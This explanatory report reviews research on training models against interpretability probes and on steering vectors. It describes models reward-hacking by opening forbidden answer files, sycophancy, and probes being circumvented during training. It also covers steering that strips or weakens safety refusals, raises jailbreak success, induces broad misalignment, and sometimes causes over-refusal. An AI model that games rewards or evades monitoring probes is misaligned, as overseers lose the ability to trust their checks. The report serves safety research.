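Here r is the reward for the task, s is the probe's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.4 and two attempts solve a puzzle, each earning a reward of 1. One cheated and has a probe score of 1.5, while the other was honest and has a score of −0.5. Their adjusted rewards are 0.4 and 1.2. Ordinary training would reward both attempts equally, but with the penalty the honest one earns more.

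A probe can also reward good behavior. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations, or made-up false claims, in Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with access to web search, first labeled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated. The team trained probes to find claims and flag the doubtful ones. Gemma then chose whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades of the retractions and corrections, rewarded the good ones. Running these probes cost about one-ninetieth as much as having Gemini grade each retraction or correction.

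The resulting system hallucinated 58% less than the original model and did as well on standard benchmarks. But most of the improvement depended on keeping the probes running after training, so a customer who took only the trained weights would have benefited much less. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims. Another 13 came from fixing the claims it did make, and 35 from inserting the fixes into the answer as the model was writing, which improved the rest of the answer. The system also generated 32 possible fixes each time and used the probes to pick the best.

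### Cheating on puzzles

Goodfire's broadest test of the approach came in November 2026. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. A file contained the exact target, but the model had instructions not to open it. The model received a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle at the first attempt and 0.9 at the second, so knowing the exact target could increase its reward.

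Ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions fell to zero. When the team subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates and ended up solving 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. Penalizing a random direction had no such effect, so the probe's direction mattered. Removing every attempt in which the model opened the file from the training data worked in only one of three runs.

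The team then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, with a forbidden file that contained the best move. None of the models had trained on chess. The original model peeked at the file 30% of the time. After ordinary training on number puzzles, it peeked 99% of the time, while the models trained with a penalty peeked 0.4% of the time or less. Those models also solved 48–71% of the puzzles honestly, up from 26% for the original.

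This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model something broader than "don't open this particular file". But both tests involve a forbidden file that contains the answer, and cheating on real work takes many other forms. Also, the target in the number puzzles was always the lowest number in the range, so a model that noticed this could earn the full reward without peeking. The penalty may work less well on tasks where the model can succeed only by cheating.

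### Sycophancy and medical images

Subtracting a score from the reward didn't work for everything. Fel and colleagues also tried to prevent sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B as it learned from pairs of answers, one of which was marked as better. This training made the model more sycophantic, as measured by how often it gave in when a user told it that its answer to a factual question was wrong. Yet a language model judged fewer than 1% of the training examples to be sycophantic. Removing suspicious examples and penalizing individual answers did little better than training the model less.

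What worked was penalizing the model for relying on sycophancy when it compared the two answers:

penalty = λ × average of [(v · ∇s)(v · h)]²

Here v is the direction for sycophancy, h is the activation and s is how strongly the model prefers the better answer. The term v · ∇s is how much that preference would change if the activation moved along v, and v · h is how far the activation already extends along v. With this penalty, the model stayed about as sycophantic as it had been before this stage of training but kept nearly all the gains on general benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

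The experiment closest to what Silico advertises involved chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. In the training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. In the worst-performing group of patients, such as those with a collapsed lung but no drain, the ordinary model was right 33.3% of the time. Training on a balanced set of images raised this to 56.0%.

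Fel and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 pick out, from the features that best separated the two groups, those that weren't evidence of disease. It found drains, electrical leads and text at the edge of the image. Penalizing the model for relying on these features matched or exceeded the result from balanced data, without anyone labeling the drains for that purpose. An agent can therefore find a real fault in a model and help fix it. The result is still far from good enough for a hospital. The test is also small, with only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes the score by four percentage points.

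### How training can defeat a probe

The main objection to training against a probe is that the model can lower the probe's score without stopping the unwanted behavior. It can instead represent the behavior in a way the probe doesn't detect, and training favors whichever change is easier. If the behavior continues undetected, the developer is worse off than before, because the low score wrongly suggests that it has stopped.

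The earlier two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose a probe measures cheating along the direction (0.6, 0.8), but after training the model represents cheating along (0.8, −0.6). When the model cheats, its activation might be (4, −3). The probe computes 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0 and misses the cheating. A probe for the new direction computes 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5. Fel and colleagues call this "circumvention", to avoid suggesting that the model intends to conceal anything.

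Some safety researchers extend the objection beyond individual probes. They want developers to use interpretability only after training, as an independent test, like an exam whose questions the student hasn't seen. A method that has been part of training can no longer serve that purpose. They call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a LessWrong forum post, Satya Benson applies this argument to Goodfire's approach and warns that training pressure degrades interpretability tools.

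The concern especially matters for Goodfire because it also sells monitoring. Fel and colleagues derived one of their two directions for the number puzzles from artificial examples of honest and cheating code, much like the examples used for Goodfire's reward-hacking probes. A customer who trained a model against such a direction and then monitored it with a similar probe would have to check that the monitor still worked.

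### How well the probes survived

Goodfire replies that developers can limit the damage by controlling how the probe affects training, and that a recalibrated probe can usually detect the concept again.

If gradients flow through the probe, training can lower the score by directly changing the activations that the probe reads. Otherwise, the score acts like any other reward, and training can lower it only by making different attempts more likely. A developer can also run the probe on a separate, frozen model that reads what the trained model wrote. Changes to the trained model's activations then affect the score only if they also change the text.

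To test this, Fel and colleagues checked how well the original probe and a newly fitted one worked on the trained models. In the table, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Experiment | Original probe, before training | Original probe, after training | New probe, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles, gradients through probe | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Number puzzles, no gradients through probe | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
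| Harmful answers, gradients through probe | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Sycophancy, penalty on reliance | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The puzzle figures are accuracy, averaged over cases with and without cheating. The other figures are the chance that the probe scores a random example of the behavior higher than a random example without it.

The objection is therefore correct about the original probe when gradients flow through it. The probe became almost useless on the number puzzles. In a longer run on harmful answers, its score fell to 0.30, which means it usually rated harmful answers as less harmful than safe ones. Every version of the penalty stopped the peeking, so a customer who checked only the model's behavior wouldn't notice that the probe had failed as a monitor.

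Blocking the gradients helped a lot, but the original probe's accuracy still fell from 0.98 to 0.87–0.90, which means it made 5 to 6.5 times as many mistakes as before. Fitting a new probe solved the problem in both cases.

Running the probe on a frozen model prevents training from corrupting the probe, but the model being trained can still learn to write text that exploits it. Fel and colleagues used this method to make two models less harmful, and their scores on a test of harmful answers fell from about 0.7 to 0.01. The models also refused 14–20% of safe requests, up from 2% before training. With much longer training, they began to write long moralizing passages or repeat the same refusal, and the probe scored these responses well. A developer who relied only on the probe to decide when to stop training would have ended up with a useless assistant.

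### What critics still dispute

The new probes worked so well partly because the researchers already had labeled examples of the behavior. They also tested the probes on text that the trained models hadn't written. For the number puzzles, each trained model read attempts by the original model, which had peeked in some of them. A high score means that the trained model still represents peeking when it reads about it. The score is weaker evidence about a model that has learned to cheat in a new way, because nobody would have examples of that cheating to fit a probe on.

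Refitting the probe repeatedly during training could make matters worse. Fel and colleagues studied this in a tiny artificial network by repeatedly finding and deleting the direction of an unwanted concept. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt the concept along a new direction that an ordinary probe could detect. When they did it every 10 steps or more often, an ordinary probe detected almost nothing, but the network still used the concept and was nearly as accurate as possible.

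The network had stored the concept as a product. Suppose that the concept is either 1 or −1, and so is some other quantity that the network needs. The network stores the other quantity and the product of the two:

| Concept | Other quantity | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

The last two columns average (0, 0) whether the concept is 1 or −1, so subtracting one average from the other gives no direction to look for. Multiplying the two stored numbers still recovers the concept every time, and a more complex probe, which can multiply, read the concept almost perfectly. Something similar happened in an image model when the team repeatedly erased the background of a picture from a middle layer. The team didn't see this in its language models, but it trained all of them for far less time than a leading AI company would.

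Goodfire is optimistic because each way it found for a model to escape a probe left a trace that a suitable monitor could detect. According to Booth, Fel thinks more sophisticated tools can find patterns that simpler probes miss. But a developer has to know which tool to try, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a model might spread a concept across several layers or words, or combine it with many other quantities. Their experiments can't rule out ways of escaping a probe that the researchers didn't think to look for.

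To keep an independent test, McGrath proposes using one set of interpretability methods in training and another to check the result. Faster methods such as SAEs would guide training, while slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, would examine it before release. He calls all such solutions hypothetical for now. He also warns that if all the methods rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, they may all fail together. Even Goodfire's Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that developers should avoid some training techniques because they are too likely to cause problems.

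Naomi Saphra of Boston University told Booth that the November work "could be a breakthrough", but that its practical use would depend partly on whether the improvements were worth the effort of identifying and interpreting a model's internal patterns. Saphra had commented on a draft of the paper, so she isn't an entirely independent source. Goodfire ran all the experiments.

Scale is the largest unknown. According to Booth, Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones, and Fel and colleagues describe its effect on monitorability at that scale as an open question. Goodfire is betting that larger models represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes more accurate. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published some support for this in October 2026, when he made a preliminary estimate that about 90% of the neuron responses he examined in Qwen3-32B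 had one main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work solid but overstated in some respects, and warns that it doesn't mean interpretability will soon be solved. Even if Cammarata is right, a concept that is easy to read in a normally trained model may become harder to read once training penalizes it.

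## Do steering products make it easier to remove safety behavior?

Steering products add little for people who set out to remove a model's refusals, because free software can already do this to open-weight models. But customers who want something harmless, such as neatly formatted answers, may weaken a model's safety behavior by accident. In published experiments, steering vectors for ordinary behaviors sometimes made models much more likely to answer harmful requests, especially when the requests included a jailbreak. Several safeguards could limit the damage, but most of the evidence that they work comes from their designers.

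### Customers who want fewer refusals

As Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, people who run an open-weight model can suppress its refusals by changing its internal activations. They can also fine-tune it to refuse less. A paid steering service makes it easier for them to remove safety behavior only if it is simpler, more powerful or more precise than the methods they already have.

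Steering products probably don't make it easier to remove safety behavior, because free software can already do it. In 2026 the YouTuber PewDiePie unveiled Ajax, an "uncensored" assistant based on Qwen3.5-9B that runs on a home computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*, he removed the model's refusals with a free program that automates the process. He said he set a limit at harming oneself or other people, but Tom's Hardware considers Ajax's real limits unclear.

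A service can offer more powerful models that are too large for most home computers. Ember's larger model had 70 billion parameters. But the company running the service receives every request, so it can block requests or close an account. Someone planning to misuse a model would have more privacy running a smaller one at home.

Precision is a better selling point, since a customer may want to remove one kind of refusal and keep the rest. In its November 2024 pitch to engineers, Goodfire wrote that steering could do in minutes what would have taken months of fine-tuning. Its examples included creating characters, giving a customer service agent a company's voice, and having models engage in ways they previously "weren't willing to". Goodfire illustrated the last of these with Conscious Llama, which discussed consciousness in more depth than the original model did. That example could also cover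 safety refusals, and the post doesn't exclude them. However, Goodfire probably didn't intend to sell a way to remove safety refusals, since it had removed features connected with harmful content by the time it launched Ember a month later.

CTGT, a company that examines how models work internally for high-risk uses, directly advertised the removal of refusals. It edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, to reduce political censorship. CTGT said the original model answered 32% of 100 sensitive questions and the edited version answered 96%, according to VentureBeat's *New method lets DeepSeek and other models answer sensitive questions*. The remaining 4% involved extremely explicit content.

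Most people don't count political censorship as safety behavior, and many customers have good reasons to remove it. But CTGT also said users could adjust the strength of a model's safety features. The company believes this won't turn the model into "a reckless generator", especially if customers remove only unnecessary censorship. Its test can't confirm this, because counting answers to sensitive questions doesn't show how the edited model responds to someone who wants help with a crime.

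Customers could get much the same result without CTGT. Perplexity, an AI search company, fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on factual answers to politically charged questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes Perplexity's test of 1,000 prompts, in which judges rated all of the new model's responses uncensored, while the original had censored its answers to around 85% of sensitive questions. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) also presents a steering method for detecting and controlling censorship in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. CTGT's customers were therefore paying more for convenience and support than for a unique ability.

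In July 2026 CTGT argued that some companies have no censorship to remove. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) compared answers to 76 pairs of similar questions, with one question in each pair sensitive in China. DeepSeek V4 Flash's censorship score was 45 points higher on the sensitive questions. American models that CTGT had trained on DeepSeek's outputs to improve their financial reasoning showed no more censorship than the original American model. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows* presents this as a reason for US companies to use cheap Chinese models as teachers.

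The finding may not apply far beyond finance. CTGT's earlier test also used an American model trained on a Chinese model's outputs, but that model left most of the sensitive questions unanswered. Whether censorship carries over probably depends on what the training examples contain, and financial problems presumably include few political refusals.

### Customers who weaken refusals by accident

Xiong and colleagues studied what happens when a developer adds a steering vector for a harmless purpose and then offers the model to the public. They used three fairly old models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. One vector was meant to stop the models from refusing reasonable requests, and the team calculated it from 100 harmless instructions. The other was meant to make the models answer in JSON, the text format Ember used for saved variants. The team calculated it from 400 requests with and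 without an instruction to use JSON.

Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector reduced Gemma 7B's refusal rate on harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the model's share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%.

The team then sent the models 400 harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share that a model answers instead of refusing. The compliance vector raised Llama 3 8B's rate from 2% to 38.5%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 4% and 36% for what seems to be the same test.) The benefit on this model was tiny, because it had wrongly refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering. The JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%, although JSON has no obvious connection to safety.

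On a separate set of harmful requests, the team measured how often each model refused, using two automated judges. Each cell gives the first judge's figure and then the second's:

| Model | Original | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85%, 90% | 79%, 83% | 75%, 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25%, 86% | 11%, 30% | 23%, 83% |
| Gemma 7B | 85%, 90% | 53%, 68% | 70%, 85% |

Refusals fell in every case whichever judge was used, but the size of the drop varied. Even for the original Llama 3 8B, the measured refusal rate was either 25% or 86%, depending on the judge.

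Steering also made attacks more effective, even though the attackers could only send text and didn't know about the vector. One automated attack succeeded 77% of the time against the original Llama 2 7B, 95% with the compliance vector and 88.75% with the JSON vector. The JSON vector raised the success rates of two other attacks by only 4 and 6 percentage points. The team tested those on 50 requests, so the 4-point increase represents two requests.

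The compliance results may overstate the effect a careful developer would see. Xiong and colleagues chose the compliance vector's strength to keep answers good and refusals low, but they measured refusals on harmful questions. A developer who only wanted to stop mistaken refusals would have measured them on harmless questions and might have chosen a lower strength. The JSON vector doesn't have this problem, so its smaller effect is better evidence that steering can weaken safety behavior by accident.

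### Results for a wider range of behaviors

Li and colleagues published a broader audit in March 2026. They made vectors for nine behaviors, including sycophancy, openness and coordinating with other AI systems, and applied them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, both alone and with each of two simple attacks. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

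The largest rise in attack success rate was 57 percentage points, and the largest fall was 50. The paper's summary prints these figures as percentages, but each is the difference between two rates. A 57-point rise from 10% would give 67%, whereas a 57% rise would give only 15.7%.

Most changes were much smaller. Averaged over all behaviors and strengths, the rate moved by 1.5 to 4.2 points without an attack, depending on the model. With an attack, the average change ranged from 1.4 points on the smallest model to 20.6 on Qwen 2.5 14B. Li and colleagues write that changes without an attack were typically under 15 points, but in their opening example, a vector for self-awareness raised Qwen 14B's rate from 4% to 42%.

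A customer couldn't have predicted the effect from a behavior's name. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made models easier to attack, as one might expect, but steering toward coordination with other AI systems or toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to attack. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, so a lower attack success rate isn't always an improvement.

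Larger Qwen models generally changed more than smaller ones when the requests included an attack, even though they started from lower rates. Scores on two tests of general knowledge usually moved by less than 5 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily have missed the change in safety.

Neither study tested a commercial service or SAE features, and all the models date from 2023 or 2024. SAE features may still carry the same risk. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which steering with SAE features, and even with random vectors, weakened refusals.

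### A smaller margin between harmful and harmless

Xiong and colleagues think that steering reduces a model's "safety margin", the distance between how it represents harmful requests and the point at which it stops refusing. Suppose that a model refuses whenever a request's harmfulness score is above 5. The score is w · h, where h is the activation and w is the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding a steering vector v at strength α changes the score to:

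w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

The last term is the same for every request. If it is −2, a harmful request that scored 6 now scores 4, and the model answers it. One that scored 8 now scores 6, so the model still refuses, but by a smaller margin. An attack that lowers scores by 2 would have failed on this second request before steering but now succeeds. If the last term is positive, steering widens the margin, which would explain why some of Li and colleagues' vectors made models harder to attack.

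Xiong and colleagues support this with a two-dimensional picture of the activations in one of the last layers. The compliance vector moved 60.8% of harmful requests across the line to the harmless side, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%. But by the second judge's count, the compliance vector reduced Llama 3 8B's refusals by 56 points and the JSON vector by only 3. Crossing the line is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will answer, and the team treats the picture as only an illustration.

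Li and colleagues have stronger evidence. For each model, they calculated a refusal direction and measured how closely each steering vector aligned with it. Under one of the attacks, the correlation between this overlap and the change in attack success rate was between −0.92 and −0.95 for five of the six models, meaning that vectors that pointed further away from refusal helped the attack more. The smallest model showed no such pattern in that test, though it did in the other two conditions. These figures are rough because each model had only nine vectors, but a vendor could calculate the overlap before testing anything and then look most closely at the vectors that point furthest from refusal.

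The overlap turns out to be better for predicting the problem than for fixing it. The team removed it from each vector:

v′ = v − (v · r)r

Because r has length 1, the subtraction removes exactly the part of v that lies along r. This shrank the effect on attack success rate by an average of only 15–25% on the five larger models. For Qwen 14B, under the attack with the largest effect, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, so removing one leaves the others, or that later layers recreate the removed part. In either case, a score based on a single direction misses most of the effect.

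### Steering and broad misalignment

Weaker refusals matter only when someone makes a harmful request. More worryingly, steering for one narrow purpose could make a model behave badly in general. Researchers had already found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and they called this emergent misalignment.

Cao and colleagues reported a similar effect from steering. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, made vectors from the resulting changes in activations, and added those vectors to the original models. They then measured the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent on two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. Steering raised Qwen3.5-27B's share from 0% on both to 23% and 35%, compared with 20% and 29% for the fine-tuned version. On all six models they tested, steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning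 did.

A customer wouldn't cause this by asking for a friendlier chatbot, because the vectors came from models that the team had deliberately trained on bad examples. Vectors from models trained on secure code produced no comparable increase. The risk is greater for a company that uses vectors made by others. Neuronpedia, for instance, lets developers upload their own, and users can't tell from the numbers in a vector what data went into it.

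The benchmarks also don't fully match the paper's conclusion. Both consist of harmful requests, so a high score shows that the model refuses less across many subjects. Emergent misalignment originally meant bad answers to open-ended questions, and Cao and colleagues point out that a model can have it while still refusing harmful requests. Their main experiment is better evidence of a broad loss of refusals than of a model that misbehaves without being asked to.

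Increasing the strength first raised the share of harmful answers, then brought it down to zero. It fell because nearly all the answers had become incoherent, and the team didn't count incoherent answers. Someone who tested a vector only at a very high strength could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

### Ember's safeguards

Goodfire described three safeguards for Ember. It removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behavior. It filtered what users sent and what the model wrote. Only safety researchers whose applications it approved could study the removed features.

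Removing dangerous features makes deliberate misuse harder, but it does little to stop users from weakening safety behavior by accident. A feature for structured text or agreeable answers would pass the filter because its label doesn't mention harm. Vetting users has the same limitation, since it only limits who can use the dangerous features.

Filtering the model's output is more promising, because it can catch a harmful answer whatever caused it. If the filter is a separate model, steering the first model doesn't affect the filter. But Goodfire didn't say how its filter worked, how many harmful answers it missed or how many harmless ones it blocked.

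Goodfire's safety post includes no test results for any of the three measures, though Goodfire promises regular audits and says it works with outside researchers on testing. When Sprejer and colleagues asked Auto Steer to make models misleading, it produced a set of edits. But they didn't send the steered models harmful requests, so their results don't show whether the filters would have caught the answers.

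All three measures also depend on the customer using Goodfire's servers, so they don't apply to someone who runs Llama elsewhere with the SAEs that Goodfire released.

### Steering only harmful requests

Steering can also strengthen refusals. The simplest method pushes every activation toward refusal, which stops nearly all attacks but ruins the model for ordinary use. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, try to push only the harmful requests:

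h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix, a table of numbers that converts an activation h into a steering vector. The team calculates Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones.

Suppose harmless requests have activations such as (4, 0) and (7, 0), a harmful one has (4, 2), and Δ ignores the first number and multiplies the second by (−1, 3). The harmless requests then get a push of (0, 0), and the harmful one gets (−2, 6). Real activations don't separate this neatly, so harmless requests usually get a small push. But nobody has to choose a threshold, which a developer using Ember's conditional steering had to do.

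The team compared AlphaSteer with constant steering and with CAST, an earlier method that steers only when an activation passes a threshold. "Attacks resisted" is an average over seven kinds of attack. "Usefulness" is an average over four benchmarks that cover harmless questions, general instructions and math:

| Model | Measure | No steering | Constant steering | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
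| Llama 3.1 8B | Attacks resisted | 48% | 100% | 81% | 92% |
| | Usefulness | 67% | 29% | 30% | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Attacks resisted | 21% | 100% | 67% | 97% |
| | Usefulness | 78% | 20% | 30% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Attacks resisted | 25% | 99% | 73% | 98% |
| | Usefulness | 64% | 2% | 25% | 62% |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of each model's usefulness. Its weakest result was on Llama, which resisted one kind of attack only 63% of the time. The designers ran these tests themselves on fairly small models, and they say they don't know whether the method works on larger models or reasoning models. They also used existing kinds of attack, and someone who knew about the defense might find a more effective attack.

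CAST is the only safeguard here that a team other than its creators has tested. In that test, by Sheng and colleagues, all three models scored 0% on both math benchmarks with CAST, apparently because it misclassified math problems as harmful requests. The team was promoting a rival method, and a different threshold might have helped. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about Goodfire's claim that Ember's similar jailbreak protection had no effect on performance.

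AlphaSteer's experiments also started from unsteered models. Adding a JSON vector changes the activations that Δ takes as input, so a company that had already added one would probably need to recalculate Δ and repeat the tests.

### Safer vectors and testing after steering

A customer with a harmless goal may find it easier to build safety into the vector. Xiong and colleagues made a second compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions, which the model should answer, and 50 harmful ones, which it should refuse. With this vector, the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B was 5%, compared with 36% for the first vector and 4% for the original model. Under an automated attack, the rate was 76% with the second vector, 93% with the first and 73% for the original model.

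The new vector therefore removed most of the added risk. The team calls the study preliminary, and it covers only one model, which had little room to improve. The original model wrongly refused two of 100 harmless requests, and the safer vector reduced this to one. Success on Gemma 7B, which had wrongly refused 18%, would be more convincing.

Xiong and colleagues also advise developers to treat a steering vector like a software patch and test the model with and without it. They recommend repeating the tests, including automated attacks, whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. Unlike a feature filter, this testing doesn't require anyone to predict which vectors are dangerous. The published studies show that such tests can find problems, since a fairly small set of harmful requests revealed the largest effects.

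The advice is harder to follow when customers can change the settings themselves. Goodfire suggested giving users sliders for their communication preferences. Five sliders with five positions each give 3,125 combinations, each a slightly different model. A company could test a few presets and offer only those, or test the extremes and hope that the settings in between are no worse. Testing only the extremes is risky because Cao and colleagues found the most harmful answers at moderate strengths.

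## Can steering be used to tune persuasion and engagement?

Steering can make people more attached to a chatbot. The best evidence comes from UK researchers who steered a Llama model to act more or less like a friend and had about 2,000 people talk to it for a month. No one knows whether steering makes a model more persuasive, because the large persuasion experiments used prompts, which already work well. None of the sources below documents a company using steering to raise engagement or sales.

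Persuasion means changing what a user believes, buys or does. Engagement means keeping the user in the conversation or bringing them back later. A company may want both, but they can require different behavior from the model. A hard sell might get a user to buy once but not come back, while a warm companion can keep someone talking for months without selling anything.

### Personality sliders and bigger discounts

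Goodfire suggested sliders for communication preferences but named no customer that offered them. A slider is fairly harmless when the user controls it, but the same software would let the company adjust it too. A company could test five levels of warmth, see which one keeps people talking longest, and make that the default without telling anyone.

Goodfire's idea of bigger discounts for angry customers combines a reading of the user with a change in the reply. Suppose that a is the strength of an anger feature, from 0 to 1, and that the company sets:

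discount = 5% + 20% × a

A calm customer with a = 0.1 gets 7% off, while an angry one with a = 0.8 gets 21% off for the same complaint. This rule favors the angry customer, but a company could as easily write one that makes a companion chatbot warmer when a user seems lonely, or a sales agent pushier when a customer seems close to giving in.

A fixed tone raises fewer concerns because every user gets the same one, so a regulator can test the product by sending it ordinary messages. When the reply depends on the user's emotional state, a tester who writes calmly never sees what an upset user gets. The system can also use a reading of that state, which the user doesn't know about, to apply pressure when they are least able to resist it.

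It is less clear how much a company would gain from this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, but another found that personalization had only small effects. A psychological profile is different from a mood, so neither result shows what would happen if a system responded to anger or loneliness as it appeared.

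Reading a chatbot's internal guesses about a user could also help that user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents TalkTuner, which displays these guesses, including age, gender and education. One version lets the user change them. In the user study, the guesses about men became more accurate as the conversation went on, but those about women barely improved, and the system often got women's gender and education wrong. If a company used guesses like these to adjust replies without showing them to customers, some customers would get replies based on mistakes they couldn't correct.

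### A month with a steered chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of steering and engagement, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They steered Llama 3.1 70B toward or away from "relationship-seeking" behavior, such as joking, expressing emotion, claiming to have had experiences and showing interest in the user's life.

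They trained the steering vector on pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and one cold. In simplified notation, training minimized:

−average of log σ(dβ[log R(warm) − log R(cold)])

R(warm) is the probability of the warm reply with dv added to the activations, divided by its probability without it, and R(cold) is the same ratio for the cold reply. If adding the vector doubles the chance of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the bracket equals log 2 − log ½, or log 4. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Training randomly sets d to 1 or −1, so it also rewards a vector that makes replies colder when the system subtracts it. The team could therefore use one vector for the whole range from cold to warm.

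The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults and assigned each to one of five steering strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They talked to the model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or UK policy. Half used a model with memory of their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had just one session and answered questions again about a month later.

The table compares people who had a warm model (0.5 or 1) with those who had a cold one (−0.5 or −1). All the scales run from 0 to 100:

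| Outcome | Difference, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
| Relying on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
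| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warm model scored 11 points higher than the cold one for being engaging after the first session, but only 4 points higher after the twentieth. But sadness at the end of the week rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all the models, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of that rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues interpret these opposite trends as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern that researchers also see in addiction.

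In the study, 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. Using a warm model instead of a cold one raised this share by roughly four percentage points, or about one extra person in every 23. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one extra person in every 11. The team calls this pattern a signal of dependency, but it is based on trends in people's ratings and isn't a diagnosis.

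After a month, emotional and social health didn't differ significantly between people who used warm models and people who used cold ones, although the warm models improved mood slightly more right after a conversation. Giving the models a memory had little effect on most outcomes, which is some evidence that personalization isn't the most important factor.

Using the warm model for a month also made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious (4.9 points more than using the cold model). A single session had no effect on this belief. Steering for engagement can therefore change what people believe even when nobody is trying to persuade them.

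These results probably overstate what a company would gain, because they compare warm models with cold ones rather than a steered model with an ordinary one. The effects on engagement and attachment peaked at a steering strength of 0.5 and were weaker at 1, where the model may have seemed too intimate. The team also scored 100 other models and estimated that the typical one released in 2025 was already about as warm as their Llama at a strength of 0.28. A company might therefore be able to add only a little more warmth before the effects began to weaken.

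The trial also didn't measure engagement the way a business would. Participants earned £12 an hour and followed a fixed schedule, so their ratings don't show whether they would have talked longer or come back by choice. The closest measure was an optional goodbye to the AI at the end, which took up participants' own time. Overall, 44% chose to say goodbye, but the rate didn't differ significantly between warm and cold models.

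### Changing a model's character

Other studies measure what steered models write, but not how it affects users. Much of this work uses persona vectors, which Anthropic described in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer only has to describe a trait, such as sycophancy, in words. Software then extracts a direction for that trait from the model's activations, and the developer uses the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

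A company could use steering to make a chatbot flatter its users, or to stop it from doing so. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors for critical roles such as "skeptic" and "judge" can reduce sycophancy, though they weren't made for that purpose. Selected roles achieved 68% of a purpose-built vector's reduction in the preference for sycophantic answers on a Gemma model, and 98% on a Qwen model. The "skeptic" and "judge" vectors introduced no errors in a very small test of 16 facts, but the paper leaves open whether they harm the model's other abilities. Steering can be undone at any time, unlike the training penalty that Fel and colleagues used against sycophancy.

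Sycophancy may come along with traits customers want. When Kirk and colleagues turned their vector up from −1.5 to 1.5, sycophantic behavior rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) reports preliminary work on small models that may help explain this, in which the direction for sycophancy overlapped most with the one for extraversion. A user who moves a slider toward "friendly" may therefore get a chatbot that agrees with their mistakes. A company that wanted only the friendliness would have to test for this, which it might not want to do if it profited from the flattery.

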